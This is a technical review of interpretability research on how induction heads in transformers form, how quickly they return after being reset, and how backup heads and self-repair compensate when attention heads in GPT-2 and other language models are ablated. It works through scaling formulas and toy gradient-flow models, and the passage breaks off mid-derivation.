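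HAPAX can also be described in terms of frequency and reliability. The reliability of copying is exactly zero among the positions it counts toward the loss, because it skips every position where copying would have been right. Random skipping removes both successful and unsuccessful opportunities to copy, so frequency and reliability stay about the same. This would explain why the random mask barely affected copying.

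In another experiment, the researchers used natural text and varied the share of passages that contained at least one repeated pair from 30% to 100%. At 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, a higher share made prefix-matching scores rise faster but had no significant effect on when they started to rise. This only partly supports the data-based explanation, which predicts faster formation where repeats are common. Wang and Murfet did find an earlier start when they increased the weight of induction-related tokens. The two findings may not conflict, since more repetition also correlated with an earlier start (−0.64 across seven settings), but the correlation was too uncertain to establish an effect.

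Repetition alone was not enough either. In fully synthetic text where each token was independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%. Some of these models did show partial induction on other measures, so the result depends somewhat on the measure used. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, heads formed only when the text also had word categories and a few very common words alongside many rare ones, as natural language does.

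### When the heads first appear

The starting point depended mainly on two training settings: the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences in each weight update, and the context length $C$ in tokens. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of updates before induction heads start to form is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens, before the heads form. With 512 sequences of the same length, it gives about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. Larger batches therefore make the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. The formula fitted models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Repeating six of the settings with three random seeds gave similar results.

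Differences in batch size and context length may help explain why published figures for when induction heads form vary so much. Barez and colleagues, for example, say that the heads appeared after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models of Olsson and colleagues. No heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which leave little room for a pair of tokens to recur.

The formula also helps to judge whether the random-mask control ran long enough. The token counts in Şahin and colleagues imply about 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. At that batch size, the formula predicts a start at around step 390. In two of their additional ordinary runs, the benefit from earlier context peaked at step 1,600. A control that runs to step 5,000 continues well past both points.

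The formula gives a rough baseline for judging how quickly removed circuits return. If induction heads usually take 2,800 updates to start forming but return within 200 after a reset, something in the trained network has probably sped up their return. It need not be a remnant of the old circuit, because a half-trained model already has the useful embeddings and common word pairs that an untrained model must first learn. A fairer comparison would use a model that has reached the same stage of training without ever forming strong induction heads. Someone could train a model with HAPAX, switch it to the ordinary loss, and measure how long the heads take to appear, though the model might first have to unlearn its suppression of repeats.

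### From first formation to return

Pressure from the training data appears close to necessary for strong induction heads to form in the first place. The evidence comes from models of very different sizes and from three ways of weakening that pressure: skipping tokens, changing their weight, and changing the text itself. It doesn't show that the pressure is strictly necessary, because one or two strong heads still appeared under HAPAX.

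All these interventions began with untrained networks, however, and none removed a circuit that had already formed. The claim that a removed circuit needs the same pressure to return is therefore an inference, though there is a good argument for it. The gradient depends only on the current weights and batch, so it pushes towards an old computation only if that computation would lower the current loss. Adam's stored averages can carry a trace of earlier gradients, but only briefly.

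The main reason for doubt is that a trained network still has previous-token heads and perhaps some weak induction heads after a reset, so it may need much less reward to form a working circuit than an untrained network would. The boundary that Aoyama and colleagues found could therefore be lower the second time. Parts of the circuit might also return because they are useful for some other task.

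Testing this would require removing induction heads after they form while also withholding the reward for copying. A brief search of papers published since June 2025 found no such experiment. Şahin and colleagues tried resets with the ordinary loss, and HAPAX without resets, but report no run that combined resets with HAPAX.

Such an experiment could start with one ordinary model that has already formed induction heads and continue training four copies of it. Two would have their induction heads reset, and two would keep them. Within each pair, one copy would train with the ordinary loss and the other without any reward for copying. If the data cause the heads to re-form, the heads should return in the reset copy trained with the ordinary loss but not in the other reset copy. The copies with intact heads would show whether an existing circuit survives once training stops rewarding copying.

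HAPAX would be a poor choice for this because it penalises copying. A more neutral mask would skip every position whose preceding token has appeared before, whether or not the same token follows it again. In the sentence about the dog, it would skip "run" as well as the second "old" and "dog", so copying would not affect the loss. This mask would exclude much more of the text than HAPAX does, and the experiment would need another random mask of the same size as a control.

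## Small transformers trained with only some heads active

A reset removes induction heads but leaves other parts of their circuit, which may help the heads re-form. Researchers can measure how much each part matters by switching off some heads in a small network, or supplying part of the circuit ready-made, throughout training. Singh and colleagues did both in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* and call the method clamping.

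### A task that requires induction

Each sequence in their task contains an image and its label, another image and its label, and then one of the two images again. The network has to give that image's label. After A 0 B 1 A, for example, the right answer is 0. The images are 50 handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, and there are five possible labels. Because the researchers assign the labels at random in every sequence, the network can't learn a fixed label for each image. It has to find the earlier copy of the image and repeat the label that followed it.

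The network had two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLPs. Early in training it learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy and a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss stayed there for a while, then fell suddenly almost to zero as accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network could also label characters absent from its training data.

Induction heads formed in the second layer during this drop. The researchers measured a head's strength by subtracting its attention to the wrong label from its attention to the right one. All eight heads developed the pattern to some degree, and Head 3 did so first and most strongly.

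### Ablating heads in the finished network

After training, ablating Head 3 in the second layer lowered accuracy to about 98%, while ablating any other head in that layer made almost no difference. Because redundancy can hide a head's contribution in this test, Singh and colleagues also tested each second-layer head with the other seven ablated. With only Head 3 active, the model got 98% of the sequences right, about the same as with only Head 3 ablated. With only Head 2 active, it got 75%.

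The heads' contributions add up. When the researchers switched on the heads one at a time, starting with the strongest, the loss fell with each addition. The same happened when they left out Head 3.

The researchers also considered whether later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, but the evidence was mixed. Head 3 alone gave wrong answers on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. If Head 5 had specialised in correcting these mistakes, it should have done better than usual on those sequences, but its accuracy was 56.4% there, compared with 64.7% overall. However, when the researchers gave every head perfect attention, Heads 1 and 5 made almost no mistakes on the two labels that Head 3 was worst at copying.

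This redundancy could either help or hinder re-formation. If someone removed Head 3 from the finished network and continued training, seven other induction heads could take over its function. But with those heads, the network would already get about 98% of the sequences right, so little loss would remain to drive changes in any head. The behaviour would survive, but the removed head might return slowly or not at all.

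### Training with one head or two

To find out whether the network needed several induction heads while it was learning, the researchers trained it eight times from the same initial weights. In each run they kept a different second-layer head active and the other seven off throughout. All eight networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training sequences. The loss dropped suddenly in each run, somewhat later than with all heads active, and the timing depended on which head was on. The network could therefore learn the task with any one of the eight heads, but it learned faster with all of them.

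Among heads trained alone, Head 3 learned fastest. With Head 3 and one other head active, the loss followed almost the same course as in the full network, so adding one head made up most of the difference in speed between Head 3 alone and the full network.

Head 6 was the weakest induction head in the ordinary network, yet it learned the task when it was the only head available. This is indirect evidence that a circuit could re-form elsewhere after a removal, because heads that barely contribute can learn to do the whole computation. However, Head 6 started from its initial weights in these runs, while in a trained network it would start from the weights it had learned alongside seven stronger heads.

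How quickly a head learned when trained alone did not reliably predict how strong it became in the full network. Head 1 was the third slowest alone but became the second strongest in the full network. Across five sets of initial weights, faster heads did tend to become stronger, but the correlation was fairly loose. Heads influence each other during training, so testing each one separately may not reveal where a circuit will return.

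### Why the loss falls suddenly

Singh and colleagues then looked for the cause of the long plateau before the drop. They kept only Head 3 active in the second layer and divided the circuit into three subcircuits. The previous-token subcircuit marks each position in the first layer, the matching subcircuit uses these marks in Head 3 to find the right label, and the copying subcircuit passes that label to the output. The researchers supplied some of these subcircuits in perfect form throughout training, so the network had to learn only the rest.

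| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token part | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token part and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth exponential decline |
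| Previous-token part and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

The loss fell smoothly or nearly so when one part was missing, but suddenly when two or three were missing. The researchers conclude that the interaction between the three parts causes the sudden drop, since each is of little use until the others work.

They illustrate this with a model in which three vectors have to reach target values, and only their product counts:

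$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*} - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The stars mark the targets. When all three vectors are zero, every gradient is zero, but this point is a saddle, not a minimum. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ towards the targets lowers the loss in proportion to $\varepsilon^3$. With two vectors, the drop would be proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much larger when $\varepsilon$ is small. The network therefore stays near the saddle longer when more parts are missing.

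A damaged head can also keep part of its function. In another set of runs, the researchers fixed one second-layer head's attention at various levels of accuracy and let the other heads learn. The loss fell fastest when the fixed head attended only to the right label. It fell more slowly as the head favored that label less, and the usual plateau returned when the head attended equally to both labels. A damaged head that still attends slightly more to the right token could therefore speed up recovery.

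When the researchers fixed the head's attention entirely on the wrong label, the loss again fell smoothly. The network copied both labels from the sequence and then subtracted the wrong one. Like the shifted attention that Şahin and colleagues found, this shows that a behaviour can appear through a different mechanism when the usual one is unavailable.

The division into three parts is a simplification, because the first layer also contributed to copying. Three of its eight heads attended to the previous token. When the researchers ablated the other five but kept the second layer's attention patterns fixed, accuracy fell to 34%. Resetting the second-layer heads would leave all eight first-layer heads in place, so the network would keep some of what it needs for both matching and copying.

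The effect of the training data on recovery may also depend on which part is missing. More kinds of image slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels greatly slowed the learning of copying and did not affect matching. In a language model, the number of different tokens might affect how quickly a head relearns to copy.

### How long recovery takes when parts survive

The following calculation shows why a surviving part should speed up re-formation. It replaces the three vectors with single numbers and is not taken from any of the papers discussed here. Let $a$ be the strength of the previous-token part, $b$ of matching and $c$ of copying. The circuit's strength is $abc$, and the loss is

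$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$$

Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each number changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = (1-abc)\,ac, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = (1-abc)\,ab$$

Each part grows at a rate that depends on the product of the other two.

Start with all three at 0.01, as in an untrained network. They stay equal, so one number $x$ describes them all:

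$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2(1-x^3)$$

While $x$ is small, the bracket is almost 1, so the solution is $1/x = 100 - t$. At $t = 50$, $x$ has only doubled to 0.02 and the circuit's strength is 0.000008. In the full solution, the circuit is practically absent for 98 time units and then forms within two, with a strength of 0.1 at $t = 98.0$, 0.5 at $t = 99.1$ and 0.9 at $t = 100.0$.

Now suppose that only matching is lost, so $b = 0.01$ and $a = c = 1$. If $a$ and $c$ stay fixed, then

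$$\frac{db}{dt} = 1-b, \qquad b = 1-0.99\,e^{-t}$$

The strength reaches 0.9 when $e^{-t} = 0.1/0.99$, at $t = \ln 9.9 \approx 2.3$, and 0.95 at $t \approx 3.0$. If $a$ and $c$ can also change, they grow a little and the strength reaches 0.9 sooner, at $t \approx 1.2$. Recovery therefore takes about one to three time units instead of 100.

Resetting a whole induction head removes both matching and copying, and leaves the previous-token part. With $a$ fixed at 1 and $b = c = x$, the equation becomes

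$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x^2)$$

While $x$ is small, it grows exponentially, which is much faster than growth at a rate proportional to $x^2$. The strength reaches 0.9 at $t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(9 \times 9{,}999) \approx 5.7$, or at about 5.1 if $a$ can change too.

If $b$ and $c$ are exactly zero, all three rates are zero, because each contains $b$ or $c$ as a factor. The circuit then never recovers, even if $a$ is at full strength. The same is true of a head whose value and output matrices are both zero. If only one number is zero and the other two are 1, the missing part starts to grow at full speed.

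The table gives the time to reach a strength of 0.9 when all three numbers can change.

| Starting point | Lost parts start at 0.01 | Lost parts start at 0.001 | Lost parts start at exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts lost | 100 | 1,000 | Never |
| Two lost, one at 1 | 5.1 | 7.4 | Never |
| One lost, two at 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Making the starting value of 0.01 ten times smaller multiplies the time by ten when every part is missing, adds a little when one part survives, and makes almost no difference when two survive. This pattern is more useful than the ratios, which are not predictions for a transformer because the starting value is arbitrary and a time unit does not correspond to any number of training steps.

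The same model shows how other heads could slow a lost head's return. If they already provide a share $r$ of the required output, the loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r-abc)^2$, and the factor $(1-r-abc)$ replaces $(1-abc)$ in every rate. With $r = 0.9$, the lost head at first recovers at a tenth of the speed it would have with $r = 0$.

### From three numbers to a transformer's weights

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that three numbers are nearly enough to describe how an induction circuit forms in a simplified transformer with two layers of one head each. The model reads $N$ pairs of items and labels and then has to give the label for one of the items.

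They proved that if all weights start at zero, the weight matrices remain combinations of 19 fixed patterns, however large the model is, so training only changes 19 numbers. In their experiments, only three of these became large, and together they formed an induction circuit. The number $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label with the matching item, and $\gamma$ passes that label to the output. When the researchers trained only these three numbers and kept the other 16 at zero, the circuit formed in much the same way and slightly faster.

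The three numbers closely match the previous-token, matching and copying parts, but unlike $a$, $b$ and $c$, they begin to grow even with all three starting at exactly zero. An attention head with zero query and key weights still passes information, because it spreads its attention evenly. The average of everything in the context includes the right label, so raising $\gamma$ lowers the loss a little. The even attention in the first layer also gives each label a faint trace of its item, which is enough for $\beta$ to start growing. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have grown, the gradient on $\alpha$ becomes strong and $\alpha$ rises quickly.

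Muşat and colleagues proved that the three always emerge in this order when only these three can change. The time for $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $N$, and the times for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ in proportion to $N^2$. The $N^2$ comes from multiplying two weak signals. The second layer gives only about $1/N$ of its attention to the right label, and that label carries only about $1/N$ of the trace needed.

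Their argument also suggests how much faster the circuit would form if a previous-token head survived. Each label would then contain clear information about its item, and only one factor of $1/N$ would remain. Recovery time should therefore grow in proportion to $N$, so doubling the length of the list would double recovery time but quadruple the time for first formation. The paper does not test this prediction.

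The proof treats the query and key matrices as a single matrix. In an ordinary transformer they are separate, and the gradient of each is multiplied by the other. If an experimenter set both to exactly zero, both gradients would therefore be zero, and the head could still learn what to copy but not where to attend. The proof of the formation times also assumes that the items and labels are perfectly distinct vectors and that the question always concerns the last pair.

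### Which of several possible circuits wins

A deeper network can build an induction circuit in several places. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained models with three layers and one head per layer, where three different induction circuits are possible.

| Circuit | Previous-token head | Induction head | Strength of matching |
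|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | $\beta$ |
| Layers 1 and 3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | $\beta'$ |
| Layers 2 and 3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | $\beta''$ |

They trained several thousand of these models. In each one, they initialized $\beta$ and $\beta''$ to random values between 0 and 0.6 and every other trainable parameter to zero. After training, they tested each circuit alone and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner.

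Whether a circuit won sometimes depended on the initial matching strength of other circuits. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own matching strength, $\beta''$, started large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large initial $\beta$, which belongs to a different circuit. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both $\beta$ and $\beta''$ to start large, although $\beta''$ is not part of it.

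Musat and colleagues attribute this to the way the circuits share heads. The two circuits that start in layer 1 use the same previous-token head, so training one helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs the layer 2 head to act as a previous-token head, which conflicts with its use as an induction head. It also needs the layer 3 head to read from layer 2 instead of layer 1. A large $\beta''$ strengthens this circuit, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3 and may thereby help the one in layers 1 and 2. Plots of individual training runs appear to support this account, but the researchers didn't test it by blocking one of the circuits.

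If re-formation works similarly, prefix-matching scores from just before a reset won't always predict where the circuit will return. Suppose the circuit has formed in layers 1 and 2, and someone resets the layer 2 head. The layer 1 head still marks previous tokens, so a new induction head could form in layer 2 or layer 3. A circuit in layers 2 and 3 would be at a disadvantage because layer 2 would first need to learn to mark previous tokens. None of the models in the experiment started with a previous-token head, so the boundaries it found between winning circuits wouldn't apply directly.

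Chance can affect which heads in a layer take on which roles. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a single attention layer that must pick one informative token out of noise. All the heads first learned the same average signal and began to differ only later. In a simulation with two heads, separating took about ten times as long as learning the average. The heads separated only because of small differences in their initial weights or random variation in training, and the timing varied between runs. The same could happen among several heads reset to new random weights.

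An induction circuit can also compete with memorised answers. In a two-layer version of their model, Musat and colleagues let some tokens have a usual partner that the model could memorise. The model learned these pairs first, and the induction circuit then received a gradient only from questions that memorisation couldn't answer. Let $f_r$ be the share of questions about rare tokens, which have no usual partner, and $f_v$ the share of the remaining questions in which the token appears with an unusual partner. The gradient on the induction circuit shrinks to approximately

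$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

of its original size. If 10% of questions concern rare tokens and 20% of the others have an unusual partner, the factor is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. A trained language model has memorised many common word pairs, so after a reset the pressure to rebuild its induction heads would come mainly from phrases that it can't predict in other ways. An untrained model has no such memory at first, and this difference works against a faster return.

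The circuit that forms first may not last. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two strategies that both help and compete with each other during training. The strategy that used the context developed faster but later faded. It no longer faded when the researchers changed the data so that training didn't favour the other strategy in the long run.

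### Heads switched off from the start

All these networks are tiny and learned artificial tasks. In the image task, the network could beat chance only by using the context, whereas a language model can lower its loss in thousands of unrelated ways. Musat and colleagues also limited their three-layer models to seven adjustable numbers throughout training, which prevented the models from forming any circuit that those numbers could not describe.

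These experiments differ from re-formation mainly in timing. Singh and colleagues switched heads off before training began, when the remaining heads could still develop any function. After a removal late in training, the other heads already perform other functions, and taking over the lost computation might make them worse at those. But they would also have the surviving previous-token information from the first step of further training. The experiments therefore don't show whether a removed circuit would return faster or more slowly than it first formed.

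One experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to a removal, although the researchers ran it to check their method. They trained three networks from different initial weights and kept the finished first layer of each. They then trained a new second layer on top of each first layer, starting all three from the initial second-layer weights of one of the networks. The new layer learned much faster on that network's first layer than on the other two.

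The faster run is equivalent to training a network, returning everything after the first layer to its initial weights, and training again with the first layer frozen. The two slower runs correspond to giving those later weights new random values instead, much as Şahin and colleagues did when they reset individual heads. The comparison suggests that a surviving first layer helps most when the new weights happen to suit it, and that a circuit might return sooner if its heads were reset to their original starting weights rather than to new random ones. With only three networks, the difference could partly be luck. The first layer was also frozen, so it couldn't adapt to the new heads as it could after an ordinary reset.

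## Backup heads in GPT-2: compensation before any retraining

When an attention head is removed, other heads can sometimes compensate before any retraining. The best-documented case in a language model is a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Studies of this circuit ablated heads without resuming training, so the compensation they measured came from the existing weights.

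### How the circuit finds the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave milk to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

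"Interpretability in the Wild" measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

The circuit has 26 heads, and three groups of them carry out the three steps of the rule. Duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) bring that information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of later heads away from John. Name-mover heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. The circuit also includes induction heads, which here help detect the repeated name.

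The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed names directly through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the five most likely output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

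Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the right name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### Removing all three name movers

The researchers ablated the three name movers together by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar but removed the information about who was who. The logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4, even though the ablated heads were the ones that had been copying the answer.

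Wang and colleagues then measured which heads now affected the output directly. They selected eight that belonged to no other group and called them backup name movers. The table shows how these heads behave in the intact model.

| Heads | Behaviour before the ablation |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Much like the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to both names and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and copies it |
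| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" |

The count of eight backup heads depends on a threshold that the researchers describe as arbitrary. The heads also can't all be reacting to the ablation. Heads in the same layer read the same input, so ablating one can't change what another writes. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 therefore write the same output with or without the name movers, and can gain influence only if later layers process that output differently. The four backup heads in layer 10 can react to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not to the loss of 10.0. Only 11.2 and 11.9 can react to the loss of all three.

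The negative name movers also lowered the right name's logit less than before, and head 10.7 began to raise it. At least two changes therefore kept the logit difference high: this weaker suppression and the stronger support for the right name from other heads. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much each contributed.

The backup heads' compensation was not visible in the intact model. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. But when the researchers knocked out groups of heads in both the full model and the simpler circuit, the full model kept a much higher logit difference.

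### Did dropout create the backups?

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads came from dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each training step. A model trained with parts missing would learn not to rely on any single part.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Late MLP layers normally lowered the logit of the most likely token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

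The paper claims to disprove the dropout hypothesis. It shows that a model can develop compensation without dropout, but it tested a different model, a different task and whole layers instead of single heads. Dropout could still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that spare capacity helps during training, even though it seems useless in a finished model, whose layers nobody ablates in normal use. Gradient descent might occasionally break a component, and a network with spares would then lose less performance. If they are right, the repeated resets in the experiment by Şahin and colleagues might themselves have led the model to form extra induction heads. This is another possible reason for the threefold increase, though the experiment did not test it.

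### Compensation on ordinary text

IOI sentences are all alike, and results from such a narrow task may not hold elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models while the models read ordinary text. For each head they calculated its direct effect, meaning how much its own output raises the logit of the correct next token without help from later layers. They then defined compensation as

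$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for 0.3.

For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated somewhat for their removal on average, but rarely completely. For the same head, compensation ranged from almost none on some tokens to so much on others that the model predicted the token better without the head. The near-complete compensation in the IOI task is therefore not typical.

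Part of the effect involves no other head at all. Before the model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything else counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the logit for a case where no later head or MLP can react:

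$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

On average, this rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though the paper treats this figure as a rough guide. The rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where that head mattered most, the scale shrank in 91% of cases when the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros.

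In the other mechanism they identified, a small number of MLP neurons partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the net contribution is $0.3x$. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. The neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head they examined closely, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

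Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text while the main heads are intact. The backup heads also began to move names on IOI sentences when the researchers gave them the input that the main name movers normally read. These results fit the iterative inference hypothesis that each layer refines the model's prediction of the next token. On this view, the first head that can perform a task does so and leaves a signal that the task is done, and a later head performs it if that signal is missing.

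Induction heads may be an exception. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that neither induction heads nor previous-token heads seem to receive this kind of compensation. This doesn't contradict the evidence that models have many induction heads. In the image task of Singh and colleagues, the induction heads shared a layer, so removing one could not affect the others, which kept working as before.

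### Finding a backup that looks idle

Since single ablations can miss redundant heads, a better test removes the main heads first and measures how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grows. Let $m(X)$ be the logit difference when the heads in the set $X$ are ablated, and let $S$ now stand for the set of main heads. The growth for a head $u$ is

$$\big[m(S) - m(S \cup u)\big] - \big[m(\varnothing) - m(u)\big]$$

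The first bracket is the effect of ablating the head after the main heads have been removed, and the second is the effect of ablating it with the main heads in place. The following invented numbers compare two heads, B and C.

| | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, intact model | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| With only this head ablated | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| With the main heads ablated | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| With the main heads and this head ablated | 1.8 | 2.7 |
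| Ordinary effect | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Effect once the main heads are gone | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Growth | 1.4 | 0.0 |

When each head is ablated alone, C appears six times as important as B. B can be identified as the backup only because its effect grows when the primary head is removed. If B had no effect when ablated alone, no single ablation could distinguish it from a head unrelated to the task.

A head's effect can grow after the main heads are removed even if it hasn't taken over their computation. For example, a hypothetical head D might suppress the right answer, so that ablating it in the intact model raises the logit difference by 0.9. Once the main heads are gone, D has nothing to suppress, and ablating it changes nothing. Its effect has grown from −0.9 to 0, but it has never helped produce the answer. B and D can be distinguished by their effects after the main heads are removed, which are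 1.5 for B and 0 for D.

### Release of a constant opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components such as D explain self-repair. In their account, these components oppose the main ones all the time, in proportion to the strength of the signal, and an ablation removes what they were opposing without switching anything on.

To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They took pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let $a$ be the main component's activation on the first prompt and $a'$ its activation on the second. They set the activation to

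$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a-a')$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the component works normally. At $\lambda = 0$ it no longer favours either answer, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value that belongs to the opposite answer. At each setting, the researchers measured how much a later component $r$ supported the right answer. Between −1 and 1, the result was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

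One neuron in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has a slope $\gamma_r$ of −0.73 and, for true statements, an intercept of −0.33. It therefore lowers the margin between the right and wrong answers by 1.06 in normal operation, but by only 0.33 when the signal is gone. The margin recovers by 0.73, even though the neuron still lowers it. Someone who only ablated the main component would see compensation.

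A backup that switches on only after serious damage would give a flat line up to some threshold and then a rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines for 81 neurons and other small units across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. They call the 52 of these with negative slopes counterweights. They had selected units that write words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ in other units.

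At two intermediate settings not used for fitting, the lines' predictions were typically off by 9% of a unit's range. Curves predicted these points better, according to an appendix, so the straight lines are only approximations. They still fit the data much better than the idea that a component suddenly switches on.

### Testing the two accounts on the same circuit

Ahmad and colleagues applied the same method to the IOI circuit. They varied the signal from heads 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the circuit's ten heads in layers 10 and 11, which can react to it. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The table leaves out 11.10, whose response was curved, and 11.6, which the paper labels a backup head although it is not one of the eight backup heads identified in 2022.

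| Head | Role in the 2022 circuit | Slope $\gamma_r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 (may be zero) |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 (may be zero) |

By this measure, head 10.7, which opposes the right answer, reacted more strongly than any backup head. The slopes of the six backup heads add up to 0.26, less than a third of the slope of 10.7. Three of the four heads that behaved most like name movers in 2022 appear in the table, and their slopes are tiny. The fourth, 9.0, is in the same layer as the heads that the researchers changed. The results suggest that reduced opposition explains much of why the logit difference fell by only 5%.

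However, Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to the output, while Ahmad and colleagues measured its total effect, including the reactions of later layers. If a layer 10 head begins to copy "Mary" and 11.10 suppresses it in response, the head's direct contribution rises more than its total effect. The newer experiment also left 10.0 working, which may have reduced the reaction of 11.2 and 11.9 but makes no difference to the other heads in layer 10, since they cannot react to 10.0.

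A negative slope also doesn't mean that a head opposes the right answer. A head with an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of −0.1 contributes 0.2 in normal operation and 0.3 when the signal is gone, so it helps both times and helps more after the ablation. A backup head should behave exactly this way, yet this one would count as a counterweight. Head 10.0 also has a negative slope, and it is a name mover. According to Wang and colleagues, the heads that became the main contributors after the ablation had already slightly supported the right name before it.

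The disagreement is partly about words, since any reaction to an ablation, whether called repair or release, must already be in the weights. But the two accounts differ on whether any head takes over copying the name. A more direct check is to ablate the name movers while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs. The further fall in the logit difference, compared with ablating the name movers alone, is the part of the compensation that depends on the backup heads changing.

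### What compensation would mean for further training

None of these experiments resumed training, so the consequences for re-formation are inferred. As in the image task, compensation would leave less loss to recover and so weaken the gradient, but it may also provide a partly built replacement that training could strengthen.

The weakening can be estimated for the choice between the two names. If $d$ is the logit difference, the loss on that choice and its slope are

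$$\ell = \ln(1+e^{-d}), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dd} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

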